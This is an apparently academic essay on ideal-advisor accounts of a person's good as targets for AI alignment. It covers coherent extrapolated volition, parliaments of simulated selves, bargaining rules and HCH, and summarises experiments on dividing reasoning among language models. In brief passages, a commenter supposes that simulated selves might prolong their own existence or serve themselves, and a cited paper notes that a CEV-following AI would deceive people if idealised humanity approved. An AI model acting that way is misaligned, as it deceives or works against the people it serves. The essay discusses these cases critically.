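However, the figures of 90 and 60 per cent make sense only if there is a fact about which life is better for Ruth. On the constitutive reading, the advisor's verdict determines that fact. On the evidential reading, another account of value has to determine it, and an advisor's reliability depends on which account is correct. If only pleasure matters, a good advisor is one who can predict how Ruth will feel day to day. If achievement matters too, an advisor who predicts her feelings perfectly might still recommend the wrong life.

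Enoch thinks that ordinary practice supports this reading. People try to imagine an option more fully before they trust their desire for it, and he thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that they are tracking values independent of their desires. Sobel replies that subjectivists can propose revising ordinary thinking about value, and Enoch admits that his argument does not apply to a theory proposed as a revision.

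Someone who wants to keep the connection between a person's good and their desires could combine the evidential reading with the simple theory. The good life for Ruth would be the one in which she gets most of what she wants while living it, and an advisor would help by predicting what she would want and get. The advisor's own preferences would have no special authority. But this combination still faces the problem of the addict with a reliable supply, and the problem of how to compare the nun's desires with the shipowner's. A theorist who instead says that knowledge or friendship is good for people whatever they want avoids those problems, but has to explain why Henry is better off for knowing about beetles.

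| Repair | Perspective-loss objection | Alienation objection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only actual desires | Avoided, if desires in different lives share a scale | Mostly avoided | Gives weight to desires that rest on ignorance |
| Require an accurate picture of each option | Remains | Weaker for modest changes | An advisor may be unable to get the picture |
| Allow only advice the person could accept | Probably avoided | Mostly avoided | Excludes some goods a person would come to love |
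| Let the ideal selves vote | Partly avoided | Remains | Depends on which selves count |
| Let the person choose a trustee | Returns when the person chooses | Weaker | The choice cannot be mistaken |
| Treat the verdict as evidence | Becomes a source of error | Becomes a reason for caution | Needs another account of a person's good |

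## Replacing one advisor with a parliament of simulated selves

Treating an informed self's verdict as evidence would be useful to someone building an AI meant to benefit people. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which a very powerful AI would work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed.

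Applied to one person, CEV closely resembles an ideal advisor. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, lists three ways to extrapolate an individual: more true beliefs, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge and self-control. Full-information accounts already require knowledge and good reasoning. CEV adds self-control, which Arbital acknowledges raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Muehlhauser and crazy88 call the one-person version Personal CEV. An AI might have to work out Personal CEV for Ruth and everyone else before combining their wishes, so objections to ideal advisors could threaten the whole proposal.

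### Which of Sobel's objections carry over

Ruth's outlook will change over her life, and her informed self's outlook will change with it. At twenty-two this self might recommend painting, at forty the family business, and at seventy the convent. This is Sobel's "too many voices" objection. Choosing one age as the authority, or adding the voices together, raises the problems already seen with the nun, the painter and the shipowner. A defender could instead claim that the voices would all agree, but would have to show why.

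Muehlhauser and crazy88 think this objection is as serious for Personal CEV as for an ideal advisor, and they say the same of the worry that an advisor used to near-perfection would think Ruth better off dead. Sobel's other two objections are that an advisor in the amnesia model may misjudge the lives she suddenly remembers, and that she may go mad. These apply to Personal CEV only if it uses that model. But anyone who accepts that some lives have to be experienced, and that experiencing one can spoil the experience of another, has a strong reason to use the amnesia model.

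They also think that CEV, as a method for discovering what is good for people, can still work despite mistakes that would make a definition false. Suppose an AI wrongly concludes that Ruth would slightly prefer painting to the convent, and uses this to help decide what sort of world to build. She could still live well in a world that offers both.

In a comment on their post, Yudkowsky compares the task to programming chess. Telling a chess program to make wise and well-informed moves doesn't help. The programmer needs a test that a computer can apply, such as whether a position is won, and can then look for ways to approximate perfect play. He likes ideal-advisor theories because they suggest a similar approach, in which a programmer could start from a model of how a person decides, correct its false beliefs, and run it for longer.

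However, an estimate can be slightly wrong only if there is something to estimate. Arbital pairs CEV with a theory of moral rightness, on which to ask "What is right?" is to ask what an idealised version of the speaker would want. Someone who held the matching theory about a person's good would be returning to the constitutive reading. The AI could then safely make small errors about what Ruth's extrapolated self wants, but if her extrapolated selves disagreed, there might be no correct answer to approximate.

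### How the parliament works

The idea of a parliament comes from work on a different problem. Bostrom (2009) was asking how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. He suggested imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. He described this as a kind of metaphor that was not exactly correct and left some details open. Muehlhauser and crazy88 adapt it to one person:

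1. Simulate many versions of the person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths.
2. Choose some of them as members of the parliament.
3. Let the members vote on choices and make trades with one another.
4. Treat the result as the person's extrapolated wish.

They argue that this avoids three of Sobel's objections. Voting and trading combine the many voices, and no member has to live several lives and forget them. They add that they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had decided.

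Suppose Ruth's parliament seats the nun, the painter and the shipowner, with the ratings they gave earlier. The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Convent | Painting | Business | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each for a favourite | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Add the ratings | 15 | 22 | 15 | Painting |
| Vote on two lives at a time (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | Painting |

Voting on pairs, unlike adding the ratings, does not need a common scale, but it may not produce a winner. If the shipowner's second choice were the convent instead of painting, the convent would beat painting, painting would beat business, and business would beat the convent, all by two votes to one.

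Arbital discusses a person with circular preferences over three pizza toppings and suggests several ways to help. We could offer all three, find out which one the person would enjoy most, let them choose for themselves, or ask what they would want us to do if they understood that their preferences were circular. These suggestions are sensible for pizza, but letting Ruth choose for herself leaves her with the decision she wanted help with, and measuring enjoyment assumes that enjoyment is what makes a life good.

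It is also unclear why Ruth's good should depend on a vote. One commenter on Muehlhauser and crazy88's post points out that people do not accept a parliament as the final answer to comparing different people's well-being, and asks why it should be acceptable within one person. The case for voting may even be weaker there. Citizens have a claim to equal votes partly because they all have to live with the result, but at most one of Ruth's three selves will ever exist. If Ruth becomes a painter, the self who would have been a nun will not be there to be disappointed, so the procedure does not have to be fair to her.

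A vote can also help find the truth, as when several doctors give independent opinions. But the nun, the painter and the shipowner each nominate their own life, so at most one can be right about which is best. In Bostrom's parliament, each theory's number of seats reflects how likely it is to be true. Ruth's seats could similarly reflect how likely each self is to be right about her good, but only if there is already a fact about it. On the constitutive reading, the seats would help create that fact, and someone would have to allocate them without knowing what it was.

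### What trading adds

Trades between members might help where voting does not, because a member can give way on something she cares little about. The nun might accept a career in painting in return for a quiet hour of prayer each morning. Arbital notes that Bostrom's model lets a delegate use much of its limited influence on the decision that matters most to it.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) favours a rule under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If Ruth's three selves each vote for their own life, each life has a one-in-three chance. Rated by each self's own scores, the expected result is then 5.3 for the nun, 5.7 for the painter and 6.3 for the shipowner. All three would do better with a 90 per cent chance of painting and a 10 per cent chance of the convent, which gives them 5.5, 9.3 and 6.5.

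Each self can accept this deal without comparing her points with anyone else's. Tripling all the nun's ratings would triple both her figures and leave her choice the same. This makes bargaining a promising way around the missing common scale. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024) applies bargaining theory to the original parliament of moral theories. A standard bargaining rule, proposed by John Nash, selects the deal that maximizes the product of everyone's gains. For Ruth's selves, that is almost exactly the 90–10 deal.

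But the bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. If Ruth would then join the family firm, as her parents expect, the shipowner would already have her 10 and would refuse every other offer. So whoever chooses the fallback strongly influences the result. The 90–10 deal may also be a fair way to settle a dispute, but it is a strange account of Ruth's good. If the coin came up for the convent, that would hardly make the convent the better life for her.

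A note added to the Arbital page in 2023, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, describes a worse danger, which it credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose a randomly chosen member takes control if talks fail, and 1 per cent of the members want to make everyone else miserable. The others value a good outcome at 1 and the misery at −100, so without a deal they can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would prefer a deal that left them with an outcome worth 0 and gave the malicious members everything else. Yudkowsky agrees with Cederborg that this is enough reason to reject a random dictator as the fallback. The note is about humanity, but a parliament that seats versions of Ruth from many different paths might include one who hates herself and wants Ruth to suffer.

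These choices remain even when the rules are left vague. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to list everyone involved in a situation and the possible actions, simulate a negotiation for mutual benefit, and treat the result as the moral answer. The bargainers are different people rather than versions of one person, but the same difficulty arises because the prompt sets no voting rule or fallback. The model has to supply them, perhaps without stating them.

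### What the members know and whom they serve

Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that no member will have the experience to compare her own life with all the others. This makes the ratings less reliable. When the three selves first gave them, each was supposed to know all three lives. If each has lived only her own, only the three 10s are based on experience, and the other six ratings are guesses. Painting's total of 22 includes a 5 from a nun and a 7 from a shipowner, neither of whom has ever been a painter. Muehlhauser and crazy88 say this might be fatal to a theory that defined value, but they add that the members may still know enough between them for an AI to produce a good world.

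The members could tell each other about their lives, but they also want to win. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show how true information can mislead in such a setting. In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening. A seller knows one fact that would raise her estimate to 40 per cent, and a second that would bring it back down to 20. If the buyer pays according to how useful the information seems once she has seen it, the seller earns more by withholding the second fact. Similarly, the painter might tell the others that a gallery wants Ruth's work without mentioning that it is about to close.

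Their remedy is to let the buyer's agent inspect further information about what is on offer before deciding what to buy, and remember what it buys when making the original choice. This could help the nun see through the painter's sales pitch. But in their model the buyer has a single fixed set of preferences, and information only helps her satisfy them. The model does not cover cases where learning about a life changes what she wants, or where selves who know the same facts still disagree.

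If most of the lives open to Ruth would drive her insane, choosing the parliament's members at random could lead to what Muehlhauser and crazy88 call "a vote by the mad". The obvious remedy is to exclude mad members, but someone then has to decide which unusual outlooks count as madness.

Even if the parliament's members are sane, they may not act in Ruth's interest. A commenter on the post suggests that they might keep debating to prolong their own existence, or argue for whatever life would make the original person most like themselves. They might also decide that she is a stranger and make her life as amusing as possible. Ruth's three selves may already have the second motive, since each recommends the life that would produce someone like herself.

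Another commenter proposes fixing the criteria before any simulation begins. Ruth could choose a weighted average of things like long life, happiness and influence, have each simulated life scored on it, and pick a life she finds acceptable from the top ten. This would stop the simulated selves from changing the standard. But as someone replied, if Ruth already had a well-defined measure of what she wanted, she would not need the rest of the procedure. Any mistakes she makes in choosing the criteria at twenty-two would also remain in them.

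### Yudkowsky on losses and cravings

Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that the parliament may not help with Sobel's "better off dead" objection. If every member is used to a far better existence, they might all vote for Ruth's death. Yudkowsky replies in the comments that the members' contempt for her life probably comes from the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's current position. A loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Experimenters can exploit this to give people circular preferences, so a procedure that aims at consistent wishes has to convert these reactions into judgements of the outcomes themselves. The resulting advisor would no longer see Ruth's life as a terrible fall from its own. It would also model Ruth accurately and know that she would experience an improvement in her life as a large and joyful gain.

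This gives a defender a principled reason to remove an advisor's horror of decline while leaving her other traits alone, since the horror is part of what makes her preferences inconsistent. But an advisor can be consistent and still have contempt for ordinary lives. An advisor who thinks no life without advanced mathematics is worth living can apply that standard to every outcome without contradicting herself.

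Yudkowsky answers the objections about experience by proposing to predict a person's future desires without adopting them, as in the heroin example. This fits badly with the parliament, which he also calls the best model yet offered for the problem of too many voices. A heroin addict in the parliament would vote for heroin because he craves it, so his craving would directly influence the result. A designer could admit only versions that judge future cravings by Ruth's present values. The parliament would then contain several estimates of what the present Ruth would want on reflection, instead of selves shaped by the convent, the studio and the freight office. It would represent uncertainty about her present outlook but exclude the others.

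He also says that the only limit on the number of voices is how many the available hardware can model. More computing power would let Ruth consult more selves, but she would still need a way to decide how much weight to give each of them.

### Acting only where the selves agree

Yudkowsky's original essay proposes a more cautious response to disagreement than a parliament that always picks a winner. It uses "spread" for when a person's extrapolated wishes could turn out in several ways, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a wish to the person as they are now. Both should reduce the AI's power to steer people towards an outcome more than they reduce its power to prevent one. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake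 but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or ask its programmers.

All three of Ruth's selves reject thirty years in prison, so an AI of this kind could protect her from that and leave the choice of career to her. The perspective-loss objection is much weaker against such an AI, because the AI does not have to reach a verdict when the selves disagree widely. But this also means that it gives Ruth no help with the career choice that troubles her.

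Even prevention needs a threshold. If each self could veto any life she rated 3 or below, only painting would remain, but with a threshold of 5 the selves would veto all three lives.

Some recent writers doubt that extrapolation should be the target. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that CEV assumes there is a coherent set of values for people to discover, even if they can never fully reach it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint, and aims to support many different people pursuing different goals.

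The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that CEV requires a solution to the whole extrapolation problem. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that an AI would keep to whatever people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be. An AI following CEV would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of a kindly deception. An AI bound by the floor would be honest regardless, so it would tell Ruth that the order was about to close even if every member of her parliament had voted to keep it from her. Above the floor, the paper defers to a plurality of values, so Ruth would still have to choose among the three lives herself.

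## Whether HCH could compare lives fairly

A parliament seats people Ruth might become, so its designer has to decide which of them get seats and how much their votes count. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", avoids those decisions by using only Ruth as she is now. She answers a question with the help of copies of herself, and each copy can consult further copies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the name in 2016. He thought HCH was the best available way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

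### How the procedure works

Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine too. The definition sounds circular, but we can build it up from a Hugh with no machine:

- HCH₀(q) is Hugh's unaided answer to question q.
- HCHₖ₊₁(q) is Hugh's answer to q when he is able to consult HCHₖ.

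In HCH₁, Hugh can question copies of himself who have no help. In HCH₂, the copies he questions can each consult unaided copies, and so on. The full HCH has no last level. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, people now call this "weak HCH" because a later post extended the definition to a "strong" version.

Without a last level, the definition may not determine a single answer. If Hugh always passed his question on unchanged, nobody would work on it, and any answer would fit the definition. So he has to ask questions easier than the one he received. A tree with a fixed number of levels avoids the problem, because it ends in copies who must answer alone.

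HCH is an ideal, since nobody can copy Hugh or stop time for him while his copies work. A developer could approximate it by training a model to imitate Hugh's unaided answers, training a second model to imitate the answers he gives with the first one's help, and repeating this. Reaching the full HCH would take infinitely many rounds, as a commenter on Christiano's post points out. Every round also needs examples of Hugh at work. Proposals usually give each copy, or node, so little time because many examples of what he does in ten minutes or a day are far easier to collect than many examples of what he does in ten years.

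### Three million years of thought, one day at a time

Readers of the post discussed a tree with ten levels, in which each node has one day to think and can ask ten questions. There is one node at the top, ten on the second level, a hundred on the third, and a billion on the tenth:

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

Each of these nodes thinks for only a day, but together they do about three million person-years of thinking (1,111,111,111 ÷ 365.25 ≈ 3.04 million). Nine-tenths of them are on the bottom level and have nobody to ask.

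One commenter guessed that, at least if nodes could pass on references to material instead of copying it out, a tree of this size could go from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, but admitted that most people are less optimistic. Another objected that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. A node doesn't need to be fluent to check one line of a proof, but some node has to decide which lines are worth trying to prove.

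### Following one branch of Ruth's question

Suppose Ruth, at twenty-two, is the person in the tree, and the top node must say which of the three lives would be best for her. She writes ten questions. For each life, she asks what would happen, what it would be like, and how it would change her. Her tenth question is how to weigh the answers. The table follows one branch down to a node who can answer from memory, and shows what each node sends back.

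| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which of the three lives would be best for me? | Decides after reading ten answers |
| 2 | What would it be like for me to live in the convent? | Orderly and companionable. I would get used to the prayer. |
| 3 | How would daily prayer seem to me after twenty years? | It would probably stop boring me. There is perhaps one chance in five that I would love it. |
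| 4 | What happens to me when I do something dull every day for years? | Of ten such things, I stopped minding most and came to love two. I never kept any of them up for more than seven years. |
| 5 | What did practising scales do to me between the ages of eight and fifteen? | I hated them for four years. Then they began to steady me, especially in the winter when my grandmother was dying. |

The node on level five remembers that a dull routine once became a comfort to Ruth when she was in trouble, which could matter a great deal to the choice. On level four this memory is one of two favourable cases out of ten. On level three it is part of a one-in-five chance, and on level two it has disappeared into "I would get used to the prayer". No node was careless; the one on level two had nine other answers to fit in and no reason to think this one was special. The warning about seven years was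 also lost, so the top node cannot tell that a forecast about twenty years of prayer rests on much shorter experiences.

The person at the top node receives ten answers of perhaps a page each. Each answer could draw on 111,111,111 nodes and about 300,000 person-years of thought. She has the rest of her day to read the ten pages and choose, and she has used all her questions, so she can't ask about the scales.

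### Nobody is overloaded, and nobody has been a nun

An advisor in the amnesia model wakes up with 180 years of memories, whereas the person at the top node has Ruth's own twenty-two years, one extra day and ten pages of notes. She does not remember other lives, so the worries about misjudging those memories or going mad do not arise. The order of the lives doesn't matter either, because different copies investigate them and every copy starts from the same state. Since one person decides at the top, the tree needs no voting rule.

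HCH gets these advantages because no node lives any of the lives. If Sobel is right that judging some lives requires first-hand experience, nobody in the tree is qualified to judge those lives. The node who remembered the scales offered an analogy to prayer, and the nodes above her worked from descriptions of that analogy. Adding more nodes would not help, just as a billion copies of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, could send each other notes about red without any of them learning what it is like to see it.

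The tree is well suited to examining the familiar parts of a life. Ruth might not have thought of her piano scales if she had spent a single day on the whole question, but a node who has a day for one memory can recover much more of it. The tree could also work out what a painter's income would mean for Ruth month by month, or whether she has ever been happy living by a timetable. It would help less if the choice depends on unfamiliar parts of a life, as the choice between painting and the convent may.

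### One outlook copied a billion times

Rosati's argument implies that a person with one set of traits will misjudge lives that call for different traits. All the nodes have the traits Ruth has at twenty-two. Consulting many people often improves a judgement because their mistakes differ and partly cancel out, but the nodes will make many of the same mistakes.

Suppose a hundred nodes rate the convent after considering it from different angles. Each rating has a random error of about 3 points and is also 2 points too low because prayer bores Ruth. Averaging the ratings reduces the random error to about 0.3 points (3 ÷ √100) but doesn't correct the 2-point underestimate. With a million nodes, the random error would be 0.003 points, but the estimate the top node received would still be 2 points too low, and its precision might make her trust it more.

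Ruth may know that she has this tendency. A node could ask how often she has been wrong about things she had not tried, and another might recall that she dreaded oysters, boarding school and her first drawing class, and liked all three. The top node could then raise her estimate of the convent. The procedure helps here, but it works best for biases Ruth has already noticed in herself. She has never become devout and looked back at her earlier boredom, so she can't tell from her memories how large the correction should be. She also can't tell from them where to stop applying it, and the same reasoning would raise her estimate of heroin, which she has never tried either.

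On the evidential reading, the top node's verdict can still be useful, as any biased advisor's can. On the constitutive reading, what is good for Ruth would depend partly on details of the design. If a tree with nine levels chose painting and a tree with ten chose the convent, a defender would have to explain why one depth rather than the other determines what is good for her. The defender could appeal to the answer that the tree approaches as it grows, but this would help only if the answers eventually stopped changing.

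### Whether questions can replace an intuition

HCH depends on factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard intellectual problems by dividing them into small parts that someone can solve without knowing about the rest. Intuition looks like an exception, because people often cannot say how they reached an intuitive answer. Much of the debate has been about whether HCH could match Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for results that seemed to come to him in flashes.

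One story about Ramanujan concerns a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the numbers before a certain house add up to the same total as the numbers after it. In a street of eight houses, that house is number 6, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 and 7 + 8 both make 15. Ramanujan solved the general problem and explained that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the question.

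In this case, we can reconstruct a route to the answer. If the street has n houses and the house is number x, the condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, or (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. This is a Pell equation, which mathematicians solve with continued fractions. Defenders of factored cognition add that an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute. They also cite Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

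Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that explicit reasoning, which was enough to check Ramanujan's results, could have produced them. The experienced mathematician recognises Pell's equation because of years of practice, but cannot describe how, just as most people cannot describe how "forty" comes to mind when they see 5 × 8. Experts have many such mental steps that they cannot break down further, and a person with one day at a node has no time to develop new ones. Putting an expert at every node would help, but the tree would then be largely limited to what that expert could already recognise.

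The tree could also search instead of relying on the intuition. Some nodes could rewrite the condition in hundreds of ways while others looked up each result in a textbook. Or the tree could use an intuition that no node understands, if the intuition had a good record. If nodes had proved 99 of Ramanujan's 100 conjectures, they would have good reason to trust his next one, although a source that was reliable only where they could check it could have the same record.

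The ability to appreciate a life resembles Ramanujan's gift in some ways. The nun's love of prayer took twenty years to form, and she cannot break it into steps that would teach it to someone who finds prayer dull. But a search for a theorem can succeed without Ramanujan's gift because a node can recognise a proof when she finds one. There is no comparable test for whether prayer is worth a lifetime. As with galaxy Joe, a record of correct factual predictions would not provide one.

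The comparison also gives HCH some support, because engineers use Ramanujan's formulas without sharing his intuition. Perhaps Ruth's copies could likewise take the nun's love into account without feeling it. But they would need to know how much weight to give it, and the nun, the painter and the shipowner disagreed about that even when they agreed on all the facts.

### Giving the nodes more to go on

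The copies would not have to rely on Ruth's memories if they could read letters and diaries, or interview people who have led the lives in question. A thousand nodes could each spend a day on a different nun's account, including those of women who were bored at first and women who left. Ruth could never get through that much before she had to choose. This would bring first-hand experience into the tree, but it would be other people's experience. L. A. Paul's doubt about the vampires applies here too, because the nuns' preferences come from the life they are describing.

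Nodes with Ruth's outlook would also summarise these people's accounts on the way up. If a nun wrote that evening prayer held her completely, a node who finds prayer dull might summarise this as "she found it calming". If each of four successive summaries kept 80 per cent of the force of the text it summarised, the top node would get about 41 per cent of the original force (0.8⁴). Nodes could send up the nun's own words instead, but the top node can read only a few letters in a day, so someone with Ruth's tastes would have to pick them. This is a version of Velleman's problem about how to present the facts.

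A second change is to give some nodes much more time and a simulated life to spend it in. Three nodes could each live one of Ruth's lives for sixty years and then write to the top node. Together they would have the same 180 years of experience as the ideal advisor, but none would have to remember more than one life. They would know what each life was like for Ruth herself, which the top node could not learn from other people's letters. However, each would come back changed. The top node would receive three letters recommending three different lives, and would still be a twenty-two-year-old who finds prayer dull. The perspective-loss objection would return as a conflict between the letters. If the top node lived all three lives herself to judge the letters properly, the problems of spoiled experience, forgetting and madness would return too.

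Shorter stays would be a compromise. After a year in the convent, a node would know much more about it than Ruth does and might still be recognisably Ruth, but she would be guessing about the other nineteen years. Long simulated lives remove the practical advantage of short nodes, because no developer could collect examples of how Ruth behaves over sixty years as a nun. They also make Yudkowsky's moral worry about creating people inside a simulation harder to dismiss.

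A third proposal is to let the idealised people decide what to experience. If a copy of Ruth thinks that a month of silence would improve her judgement, she can have one, in safe surroundings and when she feels ready. Supporters see this as the point of idealising people, since real people cannot choose their experiences this way. The journalist Christopher Hitchens reportedly considered waterboarding acceptable in interrogations, but quickly changed his mind after volunteering to undergo it. He presumably already knew that it was extremely unpleasant, so he seems to have learned something from the experience that a description had not taught him.

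This proposal deals well with heroin, because Ruth can foresee what it would do to her judgement and refuse it. But Hitchens could also have refused his experience, and he would have remained confident in his old opinion. A copy in comfortable surroundings has a motive to avoid painful experiences, even when the real person needs advice from someone who has had them. Ruth might regard a year in the convent as research, or as a process that makes people devout whether or not devotion is good for them. If she refuses, she has to judge by descriptions again, and if she accepts, the year may change her. In either case her present views have decided which evidence she gets, so the dilemma about who picks the procedure returns.

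### Experiments on dividing up thought

HCH also assumes that many short periods of thought can replace a long one. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption, mostly on problems with known answers.

#### People working in relay

In the autumn of 2018, 103 volunteer programmers attempted mathematical programming problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who had not seen the earlier work. The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. One chain reached 41 players and still failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody had time to find.

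The experiment doesn't show how much the relay hurt performance, because it had no proper comparison group and 15 of the 40 problems never had more than five players. Players said they made the most progress when the previous person had left a clear next step. A relay is also a simpler structure than HCH, where a node can assign separate questions and compare the answers.

#### Language models with equal budgets

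A team of language models often beats a single model simply because it does more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for this by giving both the same limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model produces as it reasons. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as finding a person, then their birthplace, then something about that place. The authors compared one continuous line of reasoning with five ways of dividing the work. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the six arrangements, averaged over four models and two sets of questions:

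| Token limit | One reasoner | Separate subtasks | Steps in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 36.9 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

With only 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned. At the higher limits, the single reasoner did best on average, and debate nearly matched it. Separate subtasks, the arrangement most like HCH, still did worse.

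Tran and Kiela explain the pattern with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to the single reasoner, and M the messages that the members of a team pass on. Because the messages are derived from C, they cannot contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Ruth's tree lost information in this way when the piano scales became "I would get used to the prayer". Something similar happened in the experiment. On one set of 1,175 questions, one of the models answered 124 correctly only as a single reasoner and 72 correctly only when it worked in sequence. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the sequence's working but not in its final answer.

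But the inequality favours the single reasoner only if it can make full use of C. When the experimenters replaced 70 per cent of the tokens in the context with random ones, working in sequence became clearly better. HCH's supporters can cite this exception, because no person could make full use of three million years of notes. HCH also does not need to win on equal budgets. Its supporters hope that a huge tree will outperform one person with a day or a year, and Ruth has no access to a single mind that has thought for three million years.

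#### Which tasks divide well

How well a team of models does compared with a single model depends heavily on the kind of task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single models with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping tools, prompts and computing power the same. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single model. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did between 39 and 70 per cent worse. Teams whose members worked independently multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose coordinator checked the results. HCH resembles the teams with a coordinator, since each node can examine the answers from the nodes below it before using them.

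Ruth's choice has elements of both tasks. Separate copies could investigate the income, hours and housing in each life. But how she would feel about prayer at forty depends on how the earlier years had changed her, and that question is difficult to divide among copies who each see one part.

Dividing a task into very small steps can work when each step has a right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle of over a million steps without a mistake. Models voted on each move separately until one option had enough support. A few steps needed more than five rounds because the models tended to make the same mistakes there, but elsewhere their errors differed enough for voting to remove them. Voting among Ruth's copies would be much less useful on the value of prayer, because the worry there is an error that all the copies share.

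Reasoners can also learn to write better notes for whoever comes next. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a small model to reason in blocks of about 8,000 tokens. After each block, the system kept only the original question and a limited amount of recent text. The model learned to include what it needed for the next block in that text, and over 24,000 tokens in total it matched or beat a model trained to reason without interruption. The 2018 relay players had no comparable training, so their results may underestimate what practised people could do. However, the model's training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. To train Ruth's copies the same way, someone would need to know which descriptions of the convent had led her to the right choice.

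#### Copies discussing moral dilemmas

In one experiment on questions of value, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, 2025) gave six language models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the harmful act was on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. All six models moved in this direction, though one did so only in groups of three. In dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly.

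The copies had the same training and received no new facts about the dilemmas, yet talking to each other changed their verdicts. Nodes in HCH send questions and answers instead of holding a discussion, and Ruth is not a language model, so the same shift need not occur in her tree. But the result is a reason to doubt that a group of copies will give a more careful version of the answer one copy would give alone. It is also harder to interpret than the results on puzzles, because the dilemmas have no answer key to show whether the discussion improved the models' judgement or distorted it.

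## Whether HCH's verdicts would be foreign to the person

HCH starts with an advantage over an ideal advisor in answering the charge of alienation. Every node in Ruth's tree is Ruth at twenty-two, with her memories, her ordinary powers of thought and her boredom with prayer. If the top node wants her to paint, Ruth can't complain that the advice comes from a godlike stranger.

Joe Carlsmith describes a similar trust in modest advisors. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can float anywhere in space and time and replay events to see how they might have gone. The ghost is endlessly patient, but it is not much cleverer than he is and can't understand anything his own brain couldn't. He trusts its perspective a lot, partly because he feels he knows what he is dealing with. He then imagines letting the ghost copy itself, experiment on its own mind and build a civilisation. At first he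 is still inclined to defer to the ghosts, but he grows less confident in them as they become harder to understand. Eventually the question of whether they have gone wrong starts to fade.

The nodes in HCH do not alter their own minds, so none of them becomes as strange as the later ghosts. But they pass conclusions to one another, and a very large group of familiar people could reach a verdict that is foreign to all of them.

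### Forty thousand familiar pages

Suppose the top node answers that Ruth should take over the shipping business and stop seeing her sister. The notes behind this answer are 40,000 pages long. Copies of Ruth wrote every page, and she could follow almost any single page in an afternoon. But at fifty pages a day, she would need 800 days to read them all. The top node hasn't read them all either, because she had time for only ten answers.

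If the conclusion depends on 5,000 steps, and each node gets her own step right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that every step is right is about 0.7 per cent (0.999 to the power of 5,000). If a second node checks each step and catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, the chance rises to about 95 per cent, so a large number of steps need not make the conclusion unreliable. Checking works well for a step about freight rates, but less well for a step such as "my sister would get over it", because the node who checks it has the same memories and hopes as the node who wrote it.

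Ruth could also read a sample of the pages herself. If one page in a hundred contains a serious flaw, reading 300 at random gives her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the whole conclusion rests on a single bad page, her chance of finding it is less than 1 per cent.

HCH's answer could be foreign to her even if no node made a mistake. One node might give up a monthly visit to her sister for a little more security, and another might give up the sisters' summer holiday for a larger fleet. Fifty such trades would end the friendship, though no node had considered ending it.

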